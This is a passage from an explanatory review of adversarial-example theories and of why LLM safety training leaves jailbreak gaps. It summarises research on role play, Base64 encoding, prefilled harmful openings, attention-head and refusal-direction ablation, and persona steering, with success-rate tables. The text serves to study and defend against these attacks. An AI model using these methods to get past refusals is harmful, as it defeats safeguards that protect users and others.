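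Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, asked what an attacker needs for transfer to succeed. Suppose he takes a step of length $\epsilon$ along the gradient of his own model, the surrogate. For a small step, the error $L$ of the target model rises by about

$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon \,\|\nabla L_{\text{target}}\| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients of the two models. If $\cos\theta$ is 0.2, the attack does a fifth of the damage of one built on the target itself. A target with large gradients is easier to attack from anywhere. They also found that simpler surrogates tend to give better attacks, because their gradients vary less from place to place.

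These accounts address different questions and are mostly compatible. Under the formula, transfer requires aligned gradients, and shared features would be one reason for gradients to align. All of the accounts concern classifiers attacked with small changes, so they may or may not explain why jailbreaks transfer between chat models.

### More features than dimensions

Research on the inside of networks looks at how they store what they have learned, which neither the linear explanation nor non-robust features describe. It often treats each feature as a direction in activation space. Here a feature is something the network represents, such as "this text is in French", which is slightly different from what Ilyas and colleagues meant by the word. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but a network can store more than $d$ features by letting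 the directions overlap a little. This is called superposition.

The cost is interference. If feature $i$ has direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ (of length 1) and strength $a_i$, a network that reads off feature $j$ gets

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(\mathbf{v}_j^\top \mathbf{v}_i)$$

The network's reading of a feature includes interference from other active features that overlap with it. On ordinary inputs few features are active at once, so the total interference stays small. For example, suppose a feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 others. If two of these are active at a strength of 1, they add 0.1 to the reading, and the network can learn to ignore anything below 0.2. An attacker who activates all 100 at a strength of just 0.1 adds 0.5, which is enough for the network to detect the feature when it is absent.

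This resembles the linear explanation in that many small contributions add up to a large one. But here the contributions come from features, and the overlaps between features determine which changes to the input work. This would also explain why adversarial changes look like noise to people, since the attacker adds a little of many unrelated features at once.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the idea in very small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. These networks store more features when each one is active more rarely, so the researchers could control the amount of superposition. Vulnerability to attack closely followed the number of features per dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Arora et al., 2026) reports that vulnerability in such models more than triples as superposition forms, for changes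 limited to a tenth of the average size of the input. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how far their results apply to real networks.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Increasing superposition made the networks more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Training the networks to resist attacks made them store fewer features. Networks without this training had about twice as much interference on average.

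In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition directly. They took versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break activations down into a large set of features with few active at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. Arora et al. caution that other differences between the classifiers could have the same effect and that nobody has ruled them out.

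Gorton and Lewis also counted active features. In the last group of layers, a clean picture activated 126 on average, and a picture altered by an attack of many small gradient steps activated 351, an increase that the superposition account predicts. But the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues raised the count only to 128, so at that depth it barely fits the prediction. Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. They think it could be the main one, but their experiments can't show how much it contributes.

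### What the attacks on crowded networks show

The most detailed test comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They gave small networks a list of numbers, each of which counted as evidence for one of $k$ classes, and trained them to name the class with the most evidence. The networks had to pass everything through $m$ dimensions. For a network that encodes the input with a matrix $\mathbf{W}_e$ and reads class $c$ along a direction $\mathbf{w}_c$, the best change for turning class $j$ into class $k$ is

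$$\boldsymbol{\delta} \propto \mathbf{W}_e^\top (\mathbf{w}_k - \mathbf{w}_j)$$

Attacks found by ordinary gradient search closely matched this prediction. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where 1 means the same direction.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula gives the steepest direction for any linear network of this form, crowded or not, and a good gradient search should find that direction. Arora et al. also say that the formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the weakness. Removing the crowding is a better test. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it stored every class at right angles to the others, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. To change the network's answer, an attacker had to change the evidence so much that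 the correct answer changed too. Since the task was the same, the crowding must have caused the weakness, at least in these small networks.

They also offer a new explanation for transfer. When classes tend to occur together in the training data, a network arranges their directions to limit interference between them, which leaves fewer possible arrangements. Networks trained from different random starting points on uncorrelated data arrived at different arrangements, and attacks transferred between them 5% of the time. The rate rose to 33% when some classes were correlated in pairs, and to 98% when all the classes were correlated and the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement. This would explain why gradients align, as Demontis and colleagues' formula requires.

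The evidence is less clear for real image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, networks built on the same general design as today's language models, and forced the information through a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also lowered its score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship". The researchers compared such side effects with those predicted from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class.

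But a classifier with only 2 dimensions for ten classes is unusual, and it labelled 58.7% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 89.3% for one with 10 dimensions. According to Arora et al., resistance to attack stayed low and roughly flat while the correlation changed. If crowding in this layer were the main cause of the weakness, reducing the crowding should have made the classifiers noticeably more robust. Crowding in earlier layers might still matter, but this experiment didn't measure it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, and say that it isn't necessary.

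There is also evidence against the simplest version of the theory. If superposition makes networks vulnerable, training them to resist attacks should always reduce it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that adversarial training reduced superposition when the task was hard for the size of the network, but when the task was easy, the network could use more features than before. Supporters can reasonably reply that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number, and Gorton and Lewis did find networks that were more robust than their level of superposition would suggest. But this reply makes the theory harder to refute unless supporters specify in advance which arrangements are safe.

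Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect superposition to non-robust features. He proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network discard its non-robust features, which leaves it fewer features to store. He trained small networks on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and the adversarially trained networks discarded exactly the 70 weak ones at every level of sparsity he tried.

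The idea is plausible, but the experiment almost guaranteed the result. Elimadi defined "non-robust" as weak and made the strong features 30 times larger. The attacker could change the input by up to a tenth of the average size of the whole input, or roughly 1 or more, while no weak feature could exceed 0.2. No network could have protected features that the attacker could overwhelm so easily. He also limited the comparison to levels of sparsity at which adversarially trained networks consistently drop more features than ordinary ones.

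### Triggers for text classifiers

All this evidence comes from images or lists of numbers. The sum $\epsilon m n$ has no direct equivalent in text, where an attacker replaces or adds whole words. But adding a few words can sometimes make a language model give a wrong answer.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short sequences of tokens that would cause the same error on almost any input. Their search starts with a meaningless placeholder and improves it one token at a time. To compare possible replacements without running the model on each, it uses the gradient with respect to the embeddings. If a token has embedding $\mathbf{e}$ and a candidate replacement has embedding $\mathbf{e}'$, the estimated change in the attacker's objective $L$ is

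$$\Delta L \approx (\mathbf{e}' - \mathbf{e})^\top \nabla_{\mathbf{e}} L$$

One target was a model that reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or neither. On pairs where the first sentence did imply the second, one trigger reduced accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. Another trigger made a reading-comprehension model give the same violent answer to 72% of questions beginning with "why". Triggers built on one model also worked on others, for every task tested. These older models are far less capable than current chat models.

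The search estimates the effect of a replacement by treating the model as linear, but its success isn't much evidence for the linear explanation. The estimate only has to be good enough to suggest promising tokens, and swapping one word for another can be a large step in embedding space.

Non-robust features fit the results better. Wallace and colleagues found that the successful triggers for the sentence-pair task contained words associated with a particular label in the training data. People asked to write a contradiction often use a negative word, so a classifier can learn to associate negative words with the label "contradiction" and rely less on the meaning of the sentences. This association predicts labels well in training but fails when an attacker inserts a negative word on purpose.

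This differs from the image case in two ways. A person can see a negative word and understand why it would predict a contradiction, but nobody can see the grain in the dog photographs. A negative word at the start of a sentence may also change what the sentence claims, so "contradiction" might sometimes be the right answer.

### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can also go wrong because of irrelevant text. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested models on school mathematics problems with an added clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. For example, if a problem asks how many pears a grocer sold in two days and mentions that six of them were rather small, a model might subtract the six. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, depending on the model, though all the models tested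 are now old.

*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes CatAttack, an automated attack that exploits this weakness. One language model proposed sentences to add to mathematics problems, and a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, tried to solve the altered problems. The researchers then added the sentences that had misled V3 to problems for stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1. Each sentence could be added to any problem without being adapted to it. Some were trivia, such as a remark about how much cats sleep, and others were misleading hints about the size of the answer.

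They report that the attack raised the chance of a wrong answer by more than 300%. The percentage is so large partly because these models rarely fail on the unaltered problems. If a model gets 2% of those wrong, a 300% increase brings its error rate to 8%. DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how often such sentences mislead the much stronger models of late 2026.

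A hint about the size of the answer probably works differently from a remark about cats. The hint gives the model a number to consider, and it might sway a person too. The effect of the remark about the pears suggests that models have learned to use every number they see, because nearly every number in a school exercise has a use. If so, this habit is similar to a non-robust feature, since it helps the model in training but an attacker can exploit it. But neither explanation accounts for why a fact about cats that contains no number would spoil a calculation.

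### Which explanations researchers have tested on text

Wallace and colleagues came closest to testing the idea of non-robust features in text when they compared their triggers with word patterns in the training data. The correlation they found supports the idea for that one task, but it is much weaker evidence than the relabelling experiment. To run that experiment on text, researchers could swap a few words in each of a set of film reviews for synonyms until a classifier changed its verdict, relabel the reviews to match, and train a new model on them. If the new model did well on unaltered reviews, the swaps must have carried real information about the verdict. The evidence for CatAttack is a rise in error rates, which doesn't distinguish between the explanations.

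Superposition is the explanation that extends most obviously from images to language. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B, an open language model, chooses between more than 128,000 tokens using vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the directions for its tokens can't all be at right angles. Arora et al. describe work that links superposition to how the errors of open language models vary with model width. Language models therefore meet the condition that made the small networks vulnerable. But Gorton and Lewis, Stevinson and colleagues, and Elimadi all ran their attacks on small artificial networks or image classifiers. To connect their results to CatAttack, someone would have to show that a sentence about cats activates features that overlap with the ones the model needs for the calculation, and that removing the overlap removes the error.

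## Why safety training leaves gaps

Jailbreaks rarely depend on the model misunderstanding the question. The chatbot that names the murderer for a librarians' quiz has understood what it was asked, so the explanations for mislabelled photographs don't obviously apply. An explanation of jailbreaks has to show why the same training leads the chatbot to refuse when the reader asks plainly but answer when he mentions a quiz.

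Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Later researchers often start from this explanation. But *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis and says that researchers still have a poor understanding of why safeguards fail under particular attacks.

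### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt that makes the first two aims conflict with the third. In one of Wei and colleagues' attacks, the user tells the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. That instruction is harmless, and developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions. But refusals seldom follow such a phrase in ordinary text, so once the model has written it, its training on that text makes an answer more likely.

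The conflict is built into the objective OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an earlier model whose method GPT-4 inherited. In simplified form, training adjusts the model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \;+\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}[\log \pi]$$

The reward reflects human preferences, including a preference for refusing harmful requests. The second term penalises the model for moving away from $\pi_0$, the model before this stage of training, and the third rewards it for still predicting ordinary text well. Wei and colleagues argue that this kind of training always trades safety against the other terms, so an attacker can look for prompts for which those terms outweigh safety.

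Mismatched generalisation occurs because safety training is narrower than pretraining. A model learns from the internet to read many languages, Morse code and many file formats, but safety training uses far fewer examples. If a user writes a harmful request in Morse code, the model may be able to read it and still not refuse, because nobody trained it to refuse requests in Morse code.

### What the 2023 experiment found

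Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including a few controls, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, leading commercial models in the spring of 2023. The main test used 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. The researchers labelled the replies by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
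| None | 3% | 0% |
| Agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Neutral greeting as the opening (control) | 6% | 0% |
| Ban on the usual words of a refusal | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed (control) | 0% | 0% |
| Most successful role play | 75% | 0% |
| Request and reply in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Only the request in Base64 | 9% | 0% |
| Only the reply in Base64 | 6% | 3% |
| Several attacks combined | 94% | 81% |
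| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The role play came from a website where users shared jailbreaks. It exploited competing objectives by giving the model detailed instructions on how to play a character and begin its reply. It was even more successful on GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 97%, but failed completely on Claude v1.3. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and the model refused even a harmless request in the same role-play prompt.

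Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits, was the main example of mismatched generalisation. Requests written in Base64 worked better against the more capable model, GPT-4, which had learned the encoding in pretraining and answered a third of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't read the request.

The controls support the idea of competing objectives, but the test was small. On GPT-4, the agreeable opening worked for seven requests and the neutral greeting for two, a difference that could partly be luck. The evidence from the other comparison is more convincing, because the ban on refusal words had eight successes and the reversed rules had none.

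Base64 is an imperfect example of mismatched generalisation. Attacks that encoded the request and also asked for an encoded reply were several times as effective as those that encoded only the request. If the only problem were that safety training had never covered encoded requests, asking for an encoded reply should have made little difference. Wei and colleagues infer that whether a model refuses depends partly on the reply it has written so far.

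### The first few tokens of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. They call this shallow safety alignment. They compared the pretrained versions of two open models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, with the versions that had gone through safety training. For 330 harmful requests, they took a harmful answer written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo and measured, at each token, how much the two versions disagreed about what should come next:

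$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{trained}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer before token $k$, and $D_k$ is zero when both versions give the same probabilities. $D_k$ was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model continued it much as the version without safety training would.

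In the extreme case, training could make a harmful answer impossible by changing its first token alone. The probability of the whole answer $h$ is a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1) = 0 \times 1 = 0$$

The publisher's chatbot would then pass every ordinary test, because it never starts a reply with "The murderer was". But if someone started its reply with those three words, the chatbot would add the name.

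Qi and colleagues suggest why training has this effect. People who write example replies don't write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer. When a model learns from ratings of its own replies, it soon starts nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, so it is rarely penalised for continuing a harmful opening. Starting with a refusal phrase is also enough to produce most of the desired behaviour. The pretrained Llama model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but the rate dropped to 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with a short apology and the beginning of a refusal.

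Starting the answer for a model can also make it less safe. The safety-trained Llama model almost never answered harmfully when it wrote its own opening, but it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, and some commercial services have let users write the start of a reply.

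Grammar and topic may partly explain the low disagreement at later tokens. Halfway through a sentence, they leave few choices for the next word, so any two models would tend to agree. They can't be the whole explanation, because further training raised the disagreement at later tokens in the next experiment.

### Training a model to change course

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples in which a refusal follows the beginning of a harmful answer. They left out the harmful beginning half the time and otherwise made it between 1 and 100 tokens long. They also included harmless requests paired with the model's original replies, to keep the model useful.

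| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix search (AdvBench requests) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings (MaliciousInstruct requests) | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The first two results are the least surprising, since training had included exactly this kind of input. The other two attacks were not in the training data. GCG is designed to make the model open with agreement, and varied sampling settings make a reply more likely to start without a refusal. Both attacks should work less well if the model can still refuse later, and both did. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The weaker attacks are good evidence that shallow training causes part of the weakness, though the evidence comes from one small model released in 2023, and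 GCG still succeeded on nearly a fifth of the requests.

Training can also affect later parts of a reply without such artificial examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages raised the average suppression of unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale across three models. It also reports that the models became more resistant to attacks that supply the opening of the reply.

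Safety alignment appears to be shallow in what the model writes, but not in what it represents. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and examined the activations there. These activations made harmful replies easy to tell from harmless ones, and increasingly so as the replies went on. The model still had the information needed for a refusal, but that information no longer determined the next word.

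### Looking for the competition inside the model

If refusal and continuation compete, some parts of the model might promote refusal and others continuation. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts among the attention heads of Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Attention heads are the separate attention mechanisms that work in parallel in each layer.

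The attack depends on where an agreeable opening is placed after a harmful request. The models usually refused when the researchers put it inside the user's turn, but complied much more often when it came just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The researchers then swapped the activations of single attention heads between the two cases to see which heads affected the output most, and switched off the ten most influential ones one at a time. They called a head a safety head if switching it off made the attack work more often, and a continuation head if it made the attack work less often.

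The paper's account of the swapping step is muddled. As described, its score would be highest for heads that make no difference. The later tests, in which the researchers changed selected heads and counted successful attacks, don't depend on that score. These are the results for three heads of each kind in Llama 2, which has 1,024 heads in total:

| Change to three heads | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
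|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| Safety heads off | 34.0% | 38.0% | 75.0% |
| Continuation heads off | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Random heads off | 15.6% | 25.0% | 58.0% |
| Safety heads × 5 | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Continuation heads × 5 | 64.2% | 63.0% | 92.0% |

Deng and colleagues sorted the heads by the effect of switching them off, so the results with heads switched off are partly true by definition. The results with amplified heads are a more independent test, and they fit the idea of competition. But the attack keeps most of its success when the three continuation heads are switched off, so those heads can't be the main source of the pressure to continue. The researchers also cut off every reply after 32 tokens, which is enough to show that a model has begun to comply but not whether the full answer would have been useful.

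Llama 2 and Qwen share a conflict between refusing and continuing, but their safety heads do different jobs, so the mechanism is not the same. When Deng and colleagues asked Llama 2 directly whether requests were harmful, it identified 89.0% of the AdvBench requests as harmful, but only 51.5% with its safety heads off. For Qwen the figure was 97.1% either way. In Llama 2 these heads help the model identify harmful requests, while in Qwen they seem to affect only the refusal. Deng and colleagues leave role play, nonsense suffixes and long conversations to future work.

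### Role play and other attacks in ordinary language

Many jailbreaks contain nothing odd. An attacker may argue with the model, put the request into a story or poem, change the tense of the question, or approach the subject slowly over a long conversation. In the 2023 experiment, an attack that used poems worked on 12% of the requests, about four out of 32, for both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Deng and colleagues describe later work, called ASGuard, that traced jailbreaks using a change of tense to particular attention heads.

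Researchers have studied role play most closely. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrapped the same harmful requests in four role-play scenarios, such as a military intelligence exercise and an academic analysis of threats. They tested four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the unwrapped requests, depending on the model and the list of requests, but only between 0% and 10.4% of the wrapped ones on average. For all models except Gemma, the wrapped version also lacked the usual system prompt, which may account for some of the drop.

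In a separate test with the system prompt held constant, they split each wrapping into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer, then tried all eight combinations. Adding the instructions to the scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 percentage points, and adding the scenario to the instructions raised it by 38.4. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4. The persona mattered much less than the instructions in these attacks, which fits the idea that following instructions competes with refusal.

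Chowdhury and colleagues also checked whether the wrapping hides the harm from the model. They gave every harmful request a harmless partner on the same topic and computed the average difference between the activations for the two. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be that difference for plain requests and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ the difference for wrapped ones. Then

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \boldsymbol{\delta}, \mathbf{r} \rangle}{\|\mathbf{r}\|^2}$$

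is about 1 if the difference survives the wrapping and about 0 if it disappears. When role play had overcome a refusal, $\rho$ was still 0.75 to 0.80 at the words of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the marker where the reply begins. When the model refused despite the role play, $\rho$ at the marker was 0.26 to 0.30. The models still represented the request as harmful, but less of this information reached the point where the reply starts.

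To test whether the lost information matters, the researchers added it back at that marker, and with the best settings the models refused every time. This result probably overstates the effect, because the researchers tested the correction on the same requests they had used to compute it. A related change, which removed the average effect of the scenario, made Gemma refuse harmless requests 87.4 percentage points more often. Some of these interventions may just make a model refuse more, whatever the request.

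### Leaving the assistant character

A pretrained model can continue text in the voice of almost any character, and later training teaches it to play one of them, a helpful assistant. On this view, role play works by moving the model away from that character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this movement in *The Assistant Axis*, using three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They defined the assistant axis as the average activation for the model's normal behaviour minus the average over the roles. In all three models, this axis lay close to the direction along which the roles differed most, with evaluators and consultants near the assistant's end and bards and tricksters far from it.

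The researchers then used 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a character likely to comply. These produced harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a character. Pushing the activations towards the assistant's end made the attacks succeed much less often, and the models mostly gave harmless answers instead of refusing.

They also tried leaving the activations alone unless they strayed too far. With $\mathbf{v}$ as the axis and $\tau$ as the lowest permitted value, the rule is

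$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{v}\,\min(\langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{v} \rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

so a value below $\tau$ goes up to $\tau$ and any other value stays the same. On Qwen and Llama this reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% with no loss on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the limit that gave the best results on these same tests, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic. Even so, about 40% of the harmful replies remained.

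A model's distance from the assistant persona only moderately predicts harmful replies. When Lu and colleagues gave models a role in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next, distance after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful replies at 0.39 to 0.52, which explains at most about a quarter of the variation. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave harmful answers more often.

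The persona account also doesn't easily explain Chowdhury and colleagues' results. Their characters were mostly professional analysts, the kind of role that Lu and colleagues found close to the assistant, yet refusals almost vanished. The models and wrappings differed, so this isn't a direct contradiction, but a model can apparently stop refusing while staying fairly close to its usual character.

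Other experiments suggest that persona and refusal are distinct but interact. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports tests on Falcon-Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention. Strengthening refusal alone left the success rate of role-play attacks at 38.0%, and suppressing the persona alone left it at 79.5%, but doing both reduced it to 17.5%. On Mistral 7B, which uses attention, doing both reduced the rate only from 86.0% to 51.0%.

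Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, added a direction representing a compliant character to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, although more than half of the resulting replies were incoherent or otherwise defective. Removing the direction brought the rate back to 96.8%. Zhong and Li treat this as their strongest evidence that refusal depends on persona, but they removed the direction in the same layer where they had added it, which mostly undoes the change. Removing it two layers later brought the rate back to 85.9%. This result is more informative because the layers in between had already processed the altered activations.

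Giving a model a persona can also make it safer. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), assigning a model the role of a safety monitor raised its refusals of JailbreakBench attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025), by contrast, reports that optimised persona prompts reduced GPT-4o's refusals of AdvBench requests from 99.2% to 0.8%. Telling the model in the system prompt that it doesn't easily adopt a bad persona and knows right from wrong brought refusals back up to 48.5%. These figures measure only refusals, so they don't show how often the models gave useful answers.

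### Drift in long conversations

A model can leave its assistant character without any attack. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models they tested stayed close to the assistant character while helping with code or writing, but drifted from it when users described emotional problems or pressed the models about their own nature. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work in which Llama 2 70B drifted noticeably within eight rounds of talking to itself.

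The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply lay on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. These measurements don't support the idea that the model drifts a little further with each turn. A long conversation may matter mainly because it lets the user send messages that would look strange at the start.

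*ContextEcho* (2026) found drift in long programming sessions with 23 leading models from ten organisations, and it didn't build up steadily there either. Summarising the earlier conversation, which software does to save space, didn't reliably remove the drift, but a single reminder largely restored the assistant's manner. Lu and colleagues had seen little drift in programming, perhaps because their conversations were much shorter. The drift in *ContextEcho* mainly affected how models wrote and described themselves, so it isn't direct evidence that they became more willing to help with harmful requests.

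### Testing the account

The simplest rival explanation is that jailbreaks deceive the model about what the user is asking. For role play, competing objectives instead predicts that the model registers the harm and complies anyway. Chowdhury and colleagues' measurements favour competing objectives, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that some jailbreaks suppress refusal without fully changing the model's internal assessment of harm. Much of this work relies on the refusal direction, an average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests. Enciphered requests are less clear, because mismatched generalisation could mean that the model reads the cipher without registering the harm or registers the harm without refusing. Repeating Chowdhury and colleagues' measurement on Base64 requests would help to distinguish these possibilities.

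Wei and colleagues used the two principles to find new attacks, and their combined attacks were far stronger than the separate parts. The principles shouldn't have helped if jailbreaks were unrelated mistakes that developers could fix one by one. Wei and colleagues also predicted that more capable models would be vulnerable to ciphers that earlier models couldn't read. Tests by Zhu and colleagues in 2026 suggest that this was right, since Opus 4.5 could read some ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't.

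The account's main weakness is that it can explain almost any success after the fact. A request in verse might work because safety training contained few poems, or because the instruction to write a poem outweighs refusal. A nonsense suffix fits both explanations, since it is unlike anything in safety training and is designed to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. Unless researchers say in advance which cause is at work and what would remove it, the two labels classify attacks without explaining them. Shallow alignment is narrower and easier to test, and the recovery training of Qi and colleagues tested it in a way that could have counted against it.

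### Why more safety training hasn't closed the gaps

Developers can usually train a model to resist an attack they know about, but the model may not resist other attacks. In the 2023 experiment, Claude v1.3 resisted every role play, but at least one of the other attacks worked on each of the 32 requests.

Training a model against one form of an attack can make it more vulnerable to others. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) studies harmful requests written as unfinished text for the model to complete. After safety training on three kinds of unfinished text, the model became more vulnerable to most of the other kinds. The paper suggests that the model learned to recognise surface patterns, and that stopping mid-text to refuse conflicts with what it learned about coherent writing in pretraining. These explanations fit both of the causes that Wei and colleagues describe.

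Attackers can also combine methods, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of methods. With 20 methods, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model may resist several methods separately but fail when an attacker combines them.

Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models and more data won't solve the problem, because the conflict lies in the training objective and because new abilities keep creating cases that safety training doesn't cover. The second reason is stronger, since developers can resolve a conflict between objectives in favor of safety by giving it more weight. Claude v1.3's refusals of role play show that this is possible, but it also refused a harmless request framed the same way, so the added weight may make a model less useful.

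The recovery training is a reason for some optimism. With only 256 examples of harmful answers that turn into refusals, it weakened two kinds of attack absent from those examples, presumably because both relied on the same shallow training. If other attacks also share a cause, developers may not have to cover every language, cipher and character separately. But Qi and colleagues didn't test their model on role play, where a model often complies from its first word without anyone writing the opening for it.

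## How refusal is represented inside a model and how attacks suppress it

Chowdhury and colleagues tracked the effect of role play by comparing a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues had shown in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that a difference of this kind can control whether a model refuses. In each of the 13 open chat models they studied, which had up to 72 billion parameters, they found a direction in activation space that controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the model from refusing, and adding it made the model refuse. Researchers have since found that a model has more than one such direction and represents the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal.

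### Removing and adding the refusal direction

To find the direction, researchers give a model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They record the activations near the end of each prompt, where the model has read the whole request, and subtract one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{r}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{h}^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{h}^{(l)}(x)$$

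Here $\mathbf{h}^{(l)}(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$ for prompt $x$. Averaging mostly cancels out the topic and wording of individual requests and leaves what the harmful requests have in common. The researchers then pick the layer where the direction works best on a separate set of requests.

A difference between two averages might have nothing to do with how the model behaves. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations while the model is running. With $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ as the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the two interventions are

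$$\text{removing: } \mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}} \qquad\qquad \text{adding: } \mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

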